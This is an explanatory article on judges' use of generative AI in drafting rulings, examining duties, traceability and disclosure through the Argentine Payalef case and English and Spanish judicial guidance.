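# AI-Assisted Court Rulings: Judges' Duties, Traceability and Accountability

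## What a judge answers for, and what it means to trace a ruling

A court ruling is a judge's decision on a dispute and the judge's explanation for it. Since about 2023, judges in many countries have used generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text in response to instructions, to help prepare their rulings. Some use it to search case law or summarise long files, and a few have it write a draft. Courts, regulators and legal scholars disagree about what these judges owe to others. Some think it is enough for the judge to read the text, sign it and answer for it, much as judges have long done with their clerks' drafts. Others think the court should also record what the software did, tell the parties, or let outsiders check.

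### The duties that AI touches

The obligations of judicial office are often called functional duties, and breaching one can lead to discipline. National codes word these duties differently but overlap considerably, partly because some states have adopted and others have imitated the Judicial Integrity Group's *Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*, an international code based on six values: independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence with diligence. Generative AI mainly affects four duties.

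A judge must decide personally. Under the *Bangalore Principles*, even fellow judges have no say in a decision that a judge must make independently. CEPEJ, the commission on the efficiency of justice of the Council of Europe (a European human-rights organisation separate from the EU), applies this idea to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). It says judges should not delegate the decision, the legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to AI, and may use it only for auxiliary or preparatory work. Judges need not write every word themselves, since clerks have drafted rulings for generations. But they must reach the conclusion and adopt the reasoning as their own, and it isn't obvious how much of a machine's draft a judge can accept while still doing so.

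A judge must also give written reasons that explain the facts, the law and the conclusion. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)12 of the Committee of Ministers to member states on judges* (2010) asks judges to write them in clear and comprehensible language. Reasons let the losing party see why they lost and give a higher court something to examine.

Impartiality usually means having no stake in the case and not leaning towards one side. The *Bangalore Principles* apply it "not only to the decision itself but also to the process". AI can undermine impartiality by reproducing biases in the large collections of text it learns from. A judge may also come to defer to it. CEPEJ worries about this "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion because a machine made it, and wants developers to avoid making judicial tools as persuasive as possible.

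Finally, a judge must protect the contents of the case file, which may include medical reports, bank statements or the names of children. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world. A judge who pastes a psychiatric report into one breaches this duty even if the ruling is faultless, and the breach would not be visible to someone reading the ruling.

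### Four ways of holding a judge to account

The most common check on judges is that they publish their reasons, which anyone can read and criticise. Another is appeal, in which a higher court looks at the reasons and the file and may reach a different result.

A court can annul a ruling, or set it aside, because of a defect in how the judge made it, even if the outcome was right. For example, the judge may never have heard one of the parties. The person asking for annulment must usually show that the defect harmed a party or a guaranteed right.

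Discipline applies to the judge and does not change the ruling. The Council of Europe accepts it where judges fail to carry out their duties in an efficient and proper manner, provided that an independent authority or a court conducts the proceedings and the judge can challenge the result. It also says that judges should not be disciplined for how they interpret the law or weigh the evidence, except for malice or gross negligence, and should not be held personally accountable when a higher court overrules them. So if a judge misreads a statute on time limits, the appeal court should correct the mistake, but a judge who signs a draft without reading it has arguably neglected their duties. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, relates a Californian judge's account of a similar case, in which an appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026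 for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted.

Publicity and appeal apply mainly to the text of the ruling. Annulment and discipline can also address the judge's conduct, but only if somebody learns of it, and the long-standing secrecy of deliberation makes that harder. Nobody may inspect a judge's thinking before the ruling. The usual justification is that judges must be able to try out a view and drop it, and to disagree with one another on a panel, without a government or an angry litigant using the discarded thought against them. The Council of Europe takes a similar position. It requires public and reasoned judgments, but adds that "Judges should not otherwise be obliged to justify the reasons for their judgments." Whether the same protection covers a judge's exchange with a chatbot is disputed.

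### What the software does in a judge's office

The AI tools at issue run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. According to the English guidance, a public chatbot's answer is the combination of words that the model predicts to be most likely, which may not be the most accurate one. This explains why such tools invent citations. A case reference has a very regular form (two names, a year, a volume, a page), and a model that has learned the form can produce a convincing reference to a case that doesn't exist. Invented output is generally called hallucination. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds false or impossible material to it. For a court, the first may be worse, since a wrong summary of a real document can be hard to tell from an accurate one.

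Judges have encountered both. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one American judge described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo did not exist. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. These are anecdotes, and the first judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

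Legal research companies have tried to solve the problem by connecting the model to a database of real cases, so that each answer comes with links. This helps more with invented cases than with real cases that are wrongly described. According to Wu's Washington Post report, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Stanford researchers found in 2024 that tools from two leading companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies told Wu that their tools had improved significantly since then.

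Wu also interviewed judges about how they use AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uploads the court filings before a hearing to get a timeline of the case, which would take a law clerk between 30 minutes and an hour to prepare. He may then ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weak points in a plaintiff's argument. In an age discrimination case with boxes of evidence, he would upload everything and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks for the controlling authorities on a subject in California. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, uses the tool to assess whether the law in the parties' filings is good. All three also use AI to help with drafting, and say they decide the case before they draft.

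That order matters to the duty to decide personally, and judges understandably insist on it. But AI can also affect a case outside drafting. If a tool selects the twenty passages of testimony that a judge then reads carefully, it has some influence on the result even though it wrote none of the ruling.

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued documents containing non-existent cases or false quotations. Wingate blamed a clerk's use of AI, and Neals blamed an intern's. Lawyers in the two cases spotted the mistakes.

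### A ruling on an unpaid debt

An example makes the terms used in this debate easier to understand. Suppose a wholesaler sues a café owner over three unpaid invoices of 3,000 euros each. The owner replies that she paid the second invoice in cash and that the wholesaler waited too long to sue on the first. The judge hears both sides, doesn't believe the owner paid in cash, and agrees that the claim on the first invoice came too late, so the owner owes 6,000 euros.

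The judge now uploads the file to an AI tool and asks it to summarise both sides' arguments and draft reasons for this outcome, with supporting case law. The instruction and the material supplied with it are the prompt, and the text that comes back is the output. Suppose the output is mostly good, but it mentions a cash receipt that nobody produced and, on the time limit, relies on a supreme court judgment that does not exist. Both count as fabricated citations in the broad sense of a case, quotation or fact that the AI invented and presented as real. The judge deletes the mention of the receipt but misses the false judgment and signs the ruling.

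A log is a record the court's system makes automatically, for example that this judge's account sent these documents on Tuesday morning and received this draft. An audit trail is a log protected against alteration, together with a record of the human checks, which here might show that the judge compared the draft with the file but never looked up the case law. In an audit, someone other than the judge, perhaps a court inspector, examines logs and rulings, and here might find that the false judgment passed unchanged from the output into the ruling.

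Disclosure means telling the parties or the public that AI was involved, and for what. A line at the foot of the ruling would be enough. Disclosure and logging are independent, though people often confuse them. The judge could add that line even if no log existed, and a court could keep perfect logs for years without telling the wholesaler or the café owner about them.

Traceability, the broadest of these terms, means being able to reconstruct which tool the judge used, what material it was used on, what it produced, and what the judge did with the output. CEPEJ lists traceability among the safeguards of a fair trial and, drawing on an international technical standard, takes it to mean keeping detailed logs. If our judge had used a chatbot on a private phone, the court would have no log, and any reconstruction would depend on what the judge remembered and was willing to disclose.

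Without any of this, the parties still have the ruling. The wholesaler, who lost on the first invoice, can have a lawyer look up the supreme court judgment and can appeal when the lawyer doesn't find it. But the café owner can't tell from the text whether the judge made up their mind about the cash before asking for a draft or after reading one.

### How common the use is

Between September 2023 and April 2024, UNESCO (2024) surveyed people who work in justice systems. It found that 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had guidelines or training.

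The best figures on judges alone come from Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University, working with Rodriguez, the Texas judge. From a list of 1,738 serving federal judges in the United States, they drew a random sample of 502, with each type of court represented in proportion, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. Of the 112 judges who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common purpose was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents that they file in cases, such as orders and opinions.

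Daniel Linna, who led the project, argued in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that a random sample provides a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. That is true of the 502 judges sampled, but more doubtful of the 112 who replied. The margin of error of about nine percentage points accounts only for chance in sampling, not for the possibility that judges who use AI were more or less likely to reply. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used a listed tool, the share of the 502 who had would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't rule out much between them. It is better evidence that use is widespread and mostly occasional than that the share is 60% rather than 45%.

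Some answers were also inconsistent. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Perhaps they forgot, or used AI so seldom that it didn't seem to count. Some did not know what their clerks were doing.

In CEPEJ's October 2025 survey of members of a network of national contacts, not judges, 46% of respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI. CEPEJ reports 33 respondents out of 43 member states approached, but no whole number out of 33 rounds to 46%, so the share is better given as "a little under half". A single court with a summarising tool might be enough for a contact to answer yes. The figure therefore shows how far the technology has spread across European court systems, but not what share of judges use it. Among those who confirmed use, 74% mentioned off-the-shelf products and 52% mentioned tools made or adapted for courts, with some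 mentioning both.

Volunteers' answers are even weaker evidence of how often judges use AI. Saxena reports that when 135 judges in San Diego County were surveyed, 10 to 12% responded, and most were unwilling to discuss AI at all. For *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers working with the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American body that supports state courts, interviewed 13 judges for an hour each, having picked them as early adopters. The interviews can show how judges who are willing to explain their use of AI work with it, but not how many judges use it. All 13 held that judges must remain "the deciders".

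All of these numbers depend on what judges, or people answering on their behalf, chose to reveal, and few judges routinely reveal their use of AI. According to data from Brazil's National Council of Justice, reported in Motta (2026), *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, judges' use of AI has risen sharply, but only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it.

Official bodies disagree on whether the other 94.5% are doing anything wrong. The English guidance holds judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name and adds that they are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. CEPEJ also gives the judge sole responsibility, but says the parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling the judge prepared with generative AI. The café owner would get a signed ruling with reasons under either approach,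 but she would learn about the draft only under CEPEJ's. The disagreement is over whether judges account for a ruling through its written reasons alone or also by showing how they made it.

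## The Chubut robbery case: two courts, two answers

Two courts in Chubut, a province in Argentine Patagonia, have taken opposite sides on this issue in the same case. On 17 November 2023, somebody broke a window of a flat in the town of Esquel and took 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. Prosecutors charged Raúl Amelio Payalef with robbery.

Most of the evidence came from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer who had watched the recordings testified that he recognised Payalef and a grey Renault Clio like the one Payalef drove. A forensic expert compared the recordings with photographs of Payalef and his car. The images were too poor for a full comparison, but he reported strong similarities. Payalef's lawyer, Horacio Hernández, called three witnesses who placed Payalef at work elsewhere, and he objected to the officer's and the expert's reports. The defence had seen no official record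 of how the police copied the recordings, and the expert's report was dated 8 January, although the defence had received notice of an examination on 3 January. The prosecutors never played the recordings at the trial.

Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri, sitting alone, convicted Payalef and issued a written ruling on 4 June 2025 that imposed two years and six months in prison. In section IV, he rejected Hernández's objections. He had left a line from a chatbot just above that section's heading: "Aquí tienes el punto IV reeditado, sin citas y listo para copiar y pegar" (here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste). Hernández appealed over the evidence and the sentence but did not mention the line.

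### The province's rules on AI

Chubut's courts already had rules on generative AI. On 1 April 2025 the province's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, approved its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) in a resolution, Acuerdo Plenario 5435/2025. The directives accept that court staff already use generative AI and let them continue, for tasks including drafting and summarising. A trained person must review every output before it enters a case, and staff must protect confidential data, for instance by anonymising it and using secure platforms. Staff may ask the tool for ideas or drafts, but a person must make the decision after considering the particular case.

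The directives have two gaps that matter for what followed. They do not require judges to keep a log or inform the parties, although their preamble invokes transparency and they list a lack of it among the risks of generative AI. They also have no provision on what happens to a ruling when a judge breaks the rules.

### Why the appeal chamber annulled the ruling

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, a criminal appeal chamber, annulled both the ruling and the trial on 15 October 2025 and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Neither side had asked for this, and Hernández had wanted an acquittal. The three judges, Carina Estefanía, Martín Zacchino and Hernán Dal Verme, wrote separate opinions and reached the same result for somewhat different reasons.

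All three concluded that Richeri had used generative AI on section IV. Zacchino briefly considered whether a subordinate had written the line, but Richeri had no such staff, and its neutral Spanish was typical of chatbots. He also thought the line alone could not justify annulment, since the directives permit AI.

The judges were troubled by how much they could not find out, because Richeri had not named the tool, the prompt or the material he gave it. Zacchino examined the line phrase by phrase. "Re-edited" might mean that a chatbot had polished the judge's own text, which would have been acceptable. "Without citations" meant that readers could no longer check whether the sources were real or relevant. "Copy and paste" confirmed that some of the text came from the machine, but not how much. He concluded that nobody could now tell whether Richeri had used the program to tidy his writing or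 to work out the legal answer.

The chamber still had to show why this justified annulment. Chubut's constitution requires judges to give adequate logical and legal reasons, and its code of criminal procedure does not let them substitute dogmatic assertions. Section IV did contain arguments, but Dal Verme argued that reasons of uncertain origin are no better than dogmatic ones, because the defendant can't know whose reasoning he is contesting or what sources it rests on. He checked whether the record of the verdict that Richeri had announced orally before writing the ruling could remedy this, but Richeri had only mentioned there that he had dealt with the two objections.

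The chamber also did not think it could answer the objections itself. A convicted person has the right to have a higher court review the conviction. If the chamber gave the first valid answer, Payalef would lose his legal right to a full review of that answer.

Estefanía also relied on the right to one's lawful judge (*juez natural*). Under Argentina's constitution, only a court that the law established before the events may try a person, which stops governments from setting up special tribunals or moving a case to a friendlier court. Estefanía read the guarantee as requiring a decision by a person the state has appointed for the task, with a defined competence, independence and impartiality. A program's competence, she remarked, has no limits, territorial or otherwise. Dal Verme raised a more concrete concern about impartiality, asking whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's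 earlier conviction for property offences and whether this could have influenced how it treated the disputed evidence.

There was also a data protection problem. Section IV named the defendant, the police officer and the expert, and Estefanía took this to mean that Richeri had not protected their identities as the directives require. Zacchino said only that there was a clear breach if Richeri had put personal data into the tool. His caution seems right, because Richeri could have added the names afterwards, although a judge who overlooked the chatbot's covering line probably did little editing.

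### What the chamber inferred from the missing record

The chamber annulled the ruling because it doubted how Richeri had produced section IV and believed the ruling could not stand given that doubt. It did not find that a machine had decided anything. Estefanía wrote of a probability that Richeri had delegated the decision, while Dal Verme held that the chamber had no power to establish whether he had. They left that question to the high court, which oversees the province's judges, and sent it the file.

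This reasoning has some merit. Richeri was the person best placed to remove the doubt, Payalef was facing prison, and the state owes a defendant reasons he can contest. Estefanía went further and held that judges must note their use of AI in the ruling, but she derived this duty from the principles of transparency and supervision, and the directives do not contain it. The chamber therefore counted the lack of a record against the ruling, although no rule had clearly required Richeri to make one. The judgment also does not mention anyone asking him what he had done, which weakens Zacchino's view that there was no way to know.

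The line is also weaker evidence of delegation than it looks. A "re-edited" section implies an earlier version, which may have been the judge's own draft or an earlier chatbot output. The missing citations may not have been legal authorities, because some chatbots attach source markers to their answers and users who want clean text ask the chatbot to remove them. The line is good evidence that Richeri did not read the page carefully before he signed it, but it does little to establish who first concluded that the objections should fail.

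A harder problem for the chamber is that its method catches only careless judges. A more careful judge could have delegated just as much without leaving a trace. Estefanía conceded that the appeal judges would never have discovered the AI without the line. In *Copiar y pegar*, which compares the Esquel decision with a Colombian one, Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) argues that such tracing detects carelessness, not delegation.

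Giammalva Bonfigli also compares AI tools to law clerks. Nobody seriously thinks that a clerk's draft violates the right to a lawful judge, so a machine's draft can't violate it merely because the judge didn't write it. In his view, the relevant difference is that clerks work within a system of appointment, supervision, confidentiality and discipline, which makes it possible to check the judge's control over their work. No comparable system covers a judge's private use of a chatbot. This seems a good reason to build one, but less obviously a reason to annul a ruling that a judge wrote before it existed.

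The chamber had better material but hardly used it. In section IV of the ruling, Richeri rejected the objection about the recordings and described them as "presented and played". Nobody had played them, which was one of the defence's complaints on appeal. Zacchino mentioned the mistake in a footnote. Estefanía also found the section's last paragraph odd, because Richeri seems to have weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid. Neither defect proves that a machine reasoned for him, since judges make such mistakes without AI. But anyone can find them by comparing the ruling with the trial, without knowing what was in the prompt.

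### Why the high court reversed

The prosecutors, Rafaella Riccono and María Bottini, took the case to the province's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut. It revoked the annulment on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. All five judges who signed the ruling had helped adopt the directives a year earlier, so they were interpreting their own rules.

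The judges started from the premise that annulment is exceptional. The province's code of criminal procedure allows it only when a constitutional guarantee is affected or a party suffers concrete harm. They interpreted this as excluding annulments based on conjecture or on uncertainty about how a judge prepared a ruling.

They then said that an appeal court should review the reasons the judge has expressed, which must be rational, sufficient and consistent. How the judge became convinced, and which books, colleagues or tools he consulted, are part of the intellectual work of preparing a ruling and matter legally only through the reasons that result. The law requires the judge to set out logical reasons that others can verify, but not to document the tools he used to reach them.

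The directives did not change this. Judges have a functional duty to follow them, including the parts on human control and anonymising data, but the directives do not alter the code or create separate grounds for annulment. The high court therefore held that neither Richeri's use of an AI tool nor the impossibility of reconstructing how he reached the ruling proved, by itself, that a machine had replaced his judgment or that Payalef's defence had been harmed.

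Finally, the judges relied on the secrecy of deliberation. They reasoned that a ruling need not list the materials a judge used in deliberating, and that he need not account for what he adopted or discarded, because this would compromise his independence. In their view, the chamber should have accepted that the will and the reasons behind the ruling were Richeri's.

The argument about the directives is the most convincing part of the ruling by the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut. The directives do not provide for annulment, and it would be strange for a court to read that sanction into them when their own drafters deny it is there. The argument also applies to data protection. If Richeri did send a police officer's name to a private company's servers, the officer has a grievance, but a new trial for Payalef would not remedy it. But the chamber had also relied on the code, including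 an article that invalidates acts resulting from a judge's delegation of judicial functions to subordinates. A court might reasonably refuse to extend that article to software by analogy, but the Superior Tribunal did not discuss the question.

The high court also gave little attention to the question of harm. It decided that review should fall on the expressed reasons, but did not review those in section IV. It said it could find no substantial effect on guarantees and no concrete harm, without mentioning the false statement about the recordings. Its comparison between AI and other aids to thought needed more defence than the court gave, because a judge can't ask a legal treatise to resolve Hernández's two objections and then paste in the result.

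### Could a defendant prove that a machine did the reasoning?

On paper, a defendant could still successfully challenge a ruling by proving that a chatbot had decided his case. The high court held that judges cannot delegate their function, and that human control must be real, critical and exercised before the ruling. It said that a missing record and the use of a tool do not by themselves prove that AI replaced the judge, which leaves room for other proof. The code also treats an effect on a constitutional guarantee as an alternative to concrete harm, so the defendant arguably would not also need to show that a judge would have decided the case differently.

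That proof would be hard to get. Suppose that Richeri had pasted the defence's closing speech into a chatbot, asked whether the objections were sound, and adopted the answer without further thought. The proof would be in the chat, but under the high court's rule he would not have to mention the chat in the ruling or account for it afterwards, and an appeal court that demanded it would be inspecting secret deliberation. Payalef would need a confession, a leak or another line left in the ruling by mistake, and since March 2026 a line like the one in this case is not enough. *Listo para copiar y pegar*, a commentary in the newspaper Río Negro, lists how anyone can make sure that the decision is still the judge's among the questions the reversal leaves open.

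A defendant can still challenge the ruling's reasons. If a chatbot invented a precedent or misdescribed the trial, he can point to the mistake in the text without showing where it came from. The high court's rule therefore deals reasonably well with bad machine reasoning. It offers no remedy when the machine's reasoning is good, though its defenders would reply that a defendant who was given sound reasons has lost nothing.

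Whether that reply works depends on what the defendant is owed. Three alibi witnesses supported Payalef, while an officer's recognition and an expert's comparison supported the prosecution. A competent drafter could perhaps have written adequate reasons for either convicting or acquitting him. When the evidence could support either result, the defendant has an interest in a judge making the choice, and he can't tell from the reasons whether one did.

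Courts can look into a judge's use of an AI assistant without seizing anyone's chats. Estefanía had searched for earlier cases of judges using an assistant to develop their reasons, found none, and acknowledged she might have missed some. In a closely related case in Colombia, a judge ruled in favour of an autistic child whose mother wanted him exempted from charges for therapy. The ruling included the judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers. According to Giammalva Bonfigli, the country's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and called on the judge to testify. The judge said he had decided before consulting the tool, and the court accepted this.

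Giammalva Bonfigli correctly objects that any judge could give the same answer and nobody could verify it. The answer still has some value, though, because a judge who lies to a court takes a bigger risk than one who stays silent. The Chubut decision arguably rules out even asking the question, since a judge who doesn't have to account for his materials can decline to reply.

### The remand, the judge and the rule's spread

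The high court sent the case back to the chamber, where new judges must decide the original appeal. They can consider only the grounds that the defence raised, and they must follow the high court's view of AI and annulment. Hernández had not raised the chatbot line, so they cannot consider it, but he had complained about the unplayed recordings. At the end of September 2026, Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026), an opinion column by a lawyer, described the case as back with the chamber and reported no outcome.

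The outcome of the referral about Richeri is also unclear. According to the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1257* (2025), the high court opened an ethics investigation. Giammalva Bonfigli notes that the reversal left the referral in place. On 19 November 2026 a different body, Chubut's Judicial Council, dismissed a misconduct complaint against Richeri, but the charges listed in Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) do not concern the chatbot episode. Three lawyers had accused him of selling litigation courses online, making remarks on social media aimed at his superiors, failing to step aside from a case and abusing his disciplinary powers. The high court has not visibly enforced against Richeri the functional duty that it reaffirmed in March.

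Other Argentine courts have since reasoned similarly, though about texts that judges did not write. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that in August the criminal appeal chamber in Morón, in the province of Buenos Aires, considered an appeal in which a lawyer had left fragments of a chatbot exchange. The chamber held that AI use is not in itself a ground for annulment and that the consequences depend on the actual arguments and on harm.

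A national criminal appeal chamber later cited the Chubut decision when it refused to annul a prosecutor's brief that the defence attributed to AI. Diario Judicial's *Señor Fiscal, no use ChatGPT* reports that the defence had asked for an expert computer examination and an internal audit, and that the chamber treated the request as a delaying move. Who did the reasoning matters less in a prosecutor's brief than in a ruling, because a prosecutor argues for one side and a judge decides. But if courts treated requests about rulings the same way, defendants would lose one of the few procedures that might turn up proof that a judge had delegated the reasoning to AI.

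The high court's approach still leaves room for annulment when the defect is in the ruling's text. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* mentions an appeal chamber in Azul, also in the province of Buenos Aires, that annulled a family court's decision in 2026 because it relied on false citations. It was possible to establish that the authorities did not exist without knowing how the judge had worked.

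That province's supreme court has drafted rules that would require court staff to state in the case file when and how they used AI. La Nueva's *La Corte consulta a jueces para saber cómo abordar el desafío* presents the rules as a way to prevent negligence like Richeri's. If Chubut's directives had required this disclosure, the chamber could have cited a breach of an express rule, though on the high court's reasoning the breach would not have been enough to annul the conviction.

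## The first view: the judge's signature and reasons are enough

In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. In public remarks reprinted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), he said he was "taking full personal responsibility for what I put in my judgment" and that the chatbot had only done "a task which I was about to do and which I knew the answer". Judges who think their existing duties are enough still make much the same argument.

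He claimed that a judge answers for every line of a ruling, wherever it came from, and should give a machine only work that the judge can check. On this view, the judge in the case of the unpaid invoices must answer for the false supreme court judgment whether it came from a chatbot, a tired clerk or a badly remembered textbook. Chubut's high court took roughly this position when it reversed the annulment of Payalef's conviction.

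England and Wales and Spain both have rules based on this idea. In each, a central body controls which tools judges may use. Each judge decides how to use them and does not have to tell the parties.

### The guidance for England and Wales

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023, and the current version dates from 8 October 2025. Birss, the lead judge for AI, summarised it in an April 2026 speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Judges may use AI if they wish, but they have "full and sole responsibility" for the content of a judgment and should use only systems they are sure are secure. The courts now have two such systems. Every judge can use a protected version of Microsoft's Copilot, and the courts service and the Ministry of Justice developed the other system in-house.

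The sentence that exempts judges from describing their preparatory work covers research of every kind and does not mention AI, so a judge has no more need to mention using a chatbot than visiting a library. The exemption applies "generally", but the guidance gives no example of a case in which a judge would have to describe this work.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary limits how judges use AI tools instead of requiring them to disclose that use. Judges must always read the underlying documents. The judiciary advises them against using AI for legal analysis, or for research they can't verify independently, but accepts that it can remind them of material they would recognise as correct. This is Birss's 2023 rule, restated as general advice. It is a real safeguard, because a judge who has read the transcript will probably notice when a summary adds a witness.

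In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary supplemented its guidance with the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have no web access. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that a central steering group must assess new products and uses before they go ahead, and that pilot schemes have tested how much human checking the outputs need. The judiciary therefore supervises the tools fairly closely, but its guidance does not provide for anyone to examine how a particular judge used one.

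Two pieces of advice in the guidance are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges are fully accountable. It recommends switching off the chat history in public chatbots, partly because the provider then permanently deletes conversations after 30 days. This is sensible for confidentiality, but it may destroy the only copy of the chatbot's output, probably long before an appeal court hears the case. The guidance also says that when a litigant without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, it is appropriate for the judge to ask about this and what checks the litigant made, but the litigant has no matching right to ask the judge.

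### Spain's Instruction 2/2026

The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, approved its own rules on 28 January 2026. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) rests on nine principles:

1. Effective human control: the judge's control over the tool must be real, conscious and effective.
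2. Non-substitution: the tool may not replace the judge in deciding cases, assessing facts and evidence, or interpreting and applying the law.
3. Judicial responsibility: the judge has full and exclusive responsibility for the ruling, whether or not a tool helped.
4. Independence: the tool's results may not constrain the judge's freedom of judgment, directly or indirectly.
5. Fundamental rights, including equality and the protection of personal data.
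6. Confidentiality and security of case data.
7. Prevention of algorithmic bias, against which judges must take precautions.
8. Proportionality and limited use: judges may use AI only where it is useful as support, and in proportion to the purpose.
9. Training, which judges may receive but do not have to.

Judges may use only tools supplied by the Council or the public administrations responsible for justice. The Council checks the quality of the administrations' tools and audits them. Judges can use these tools to search for law, organise case files and produce summaries or internal working drafts. They can also obtain a draft ruling if the tool generates it only when the judge wants it, the judge can change all of it, and the judge reviews it personally, completely and critically. As an exception, judges may use public chatbots for study and preparation, but only with material from open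 sources. For example, a judge could ask a chatbot to translate a foreign article, but may never give it anything from a case file.

These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge may start from a machine's draft but may not let the machine's output constrain their judgment, even indirectly. A draft that already arranges the facts and reaches a conclusion will usually influence the person editing it somewhat, and only the judge is in a position to notice.

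The Instruction requires the tools to make operations traceable, but it lists this among its data security measures, alongside preventing unauthorised access and reuse, and does not provide for using the traces to check how a judge reached a ruling. It does not require judges to keep their own records or to mention AI in the ruling. Judges can face liability for breaking the rules, and the Council has since fined one for using ChatGPT in a ruling. However, ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the Council dropped the heaviest sanction because the tool had supported his work and not replaced it.

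Limiting judges to official tools also has a weakness. In El Español's *¿Serán los jueces reemplazados por la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), the law professor Juanma Badenas imagines a citizen suing a public administration before a judge who uses an AI tool supplied by that same administration. The Council's audits partly address this problem, but the Instruction doesn't provide for publishing their results.

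### Anyone can test the reasons

Chubut's high court held that how a judge reaches a conclusion matters only through the reasons that result. Supporters can add that the duty to write reasons also disciplines how judges use a machine's suggestions, since they must support anything they adopt with an argument based on facts from the file and law that anyone can look up. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process* (2025), the president of the King's Bench Division, a senior English judge, warned that AI's opaque "black box" processes could undermine core legal values without proper regulation. Written reasons partly address that worry, as long as the judge could defend every step without the machine.

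The best reply to this view is that readers can test only what the reasons contain. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gives an example in Butler (2026), *Reimagining justice*. A judge who asks an AI tool for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case may get one that draws more on articles written for the defence, because larger firms publish more. She calls the result "a subtle tilt in perspective". A ruling built on that framework could cite real cases and describe them correctly, so someone checking the citations would find nothing wrong.

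In a case with good lawyers on both sides, the employee's lawyer can supply what the tool left out, and the judge then has to address it. The argument from reasons is therefore fairly strong for well-funded litigation, but weaker when one side has no lawyer.

Birss has suggested a useful test for when method matters, although he was talking about parties, not judges. Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights* reports his view that a party who uses AI to find relevant documents among those the other side has handed over need not say so, any more than it would mention a word search. But if the party asserts that these are the only important documents, the technique matters and the party must disclose it. Judges make similar assertions. A judge who writes that nothing in the file supports the café owner's story about the cash is relying on a search of the file, and if an AI tool did the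 searching, Birss's test seems to call for disclosure. The English judiciary avoids the problem by requiring judges to read the documents themselves. That works if they do, but they then lose much of the time a summary would save.

### Responsibility that nobody can share

A second argument is that judges must remain fully responsible for their rulings. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), Birss calls it "obviously ridiculous" that a judge could publish a non-existent case and then blame the AI. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with the "flesh-and-blood judge".

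A good practical reason for not mentioning the AI tool in the ruling is that it leaves no doubt about who answers for it. If responsibility were split between the judge and a software company, the café owner might have to pursue both. The company owes her no reasons, she can't appeal against its contribution, and no judicial council can discipline it. Some judges might also feel less bound by a paragraph labelled as written by AI.

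However, recording how someone did a job does not divide responsibility for it. A surgeon is responsible for an operation and still has to write notes on it. Sole responsibility also does not stop judges from blaming others. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge, blamed an intern when the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned him. Neals was responsible throughout, but the public learned what had gone wrong only because the errors were visible and a senator asked.

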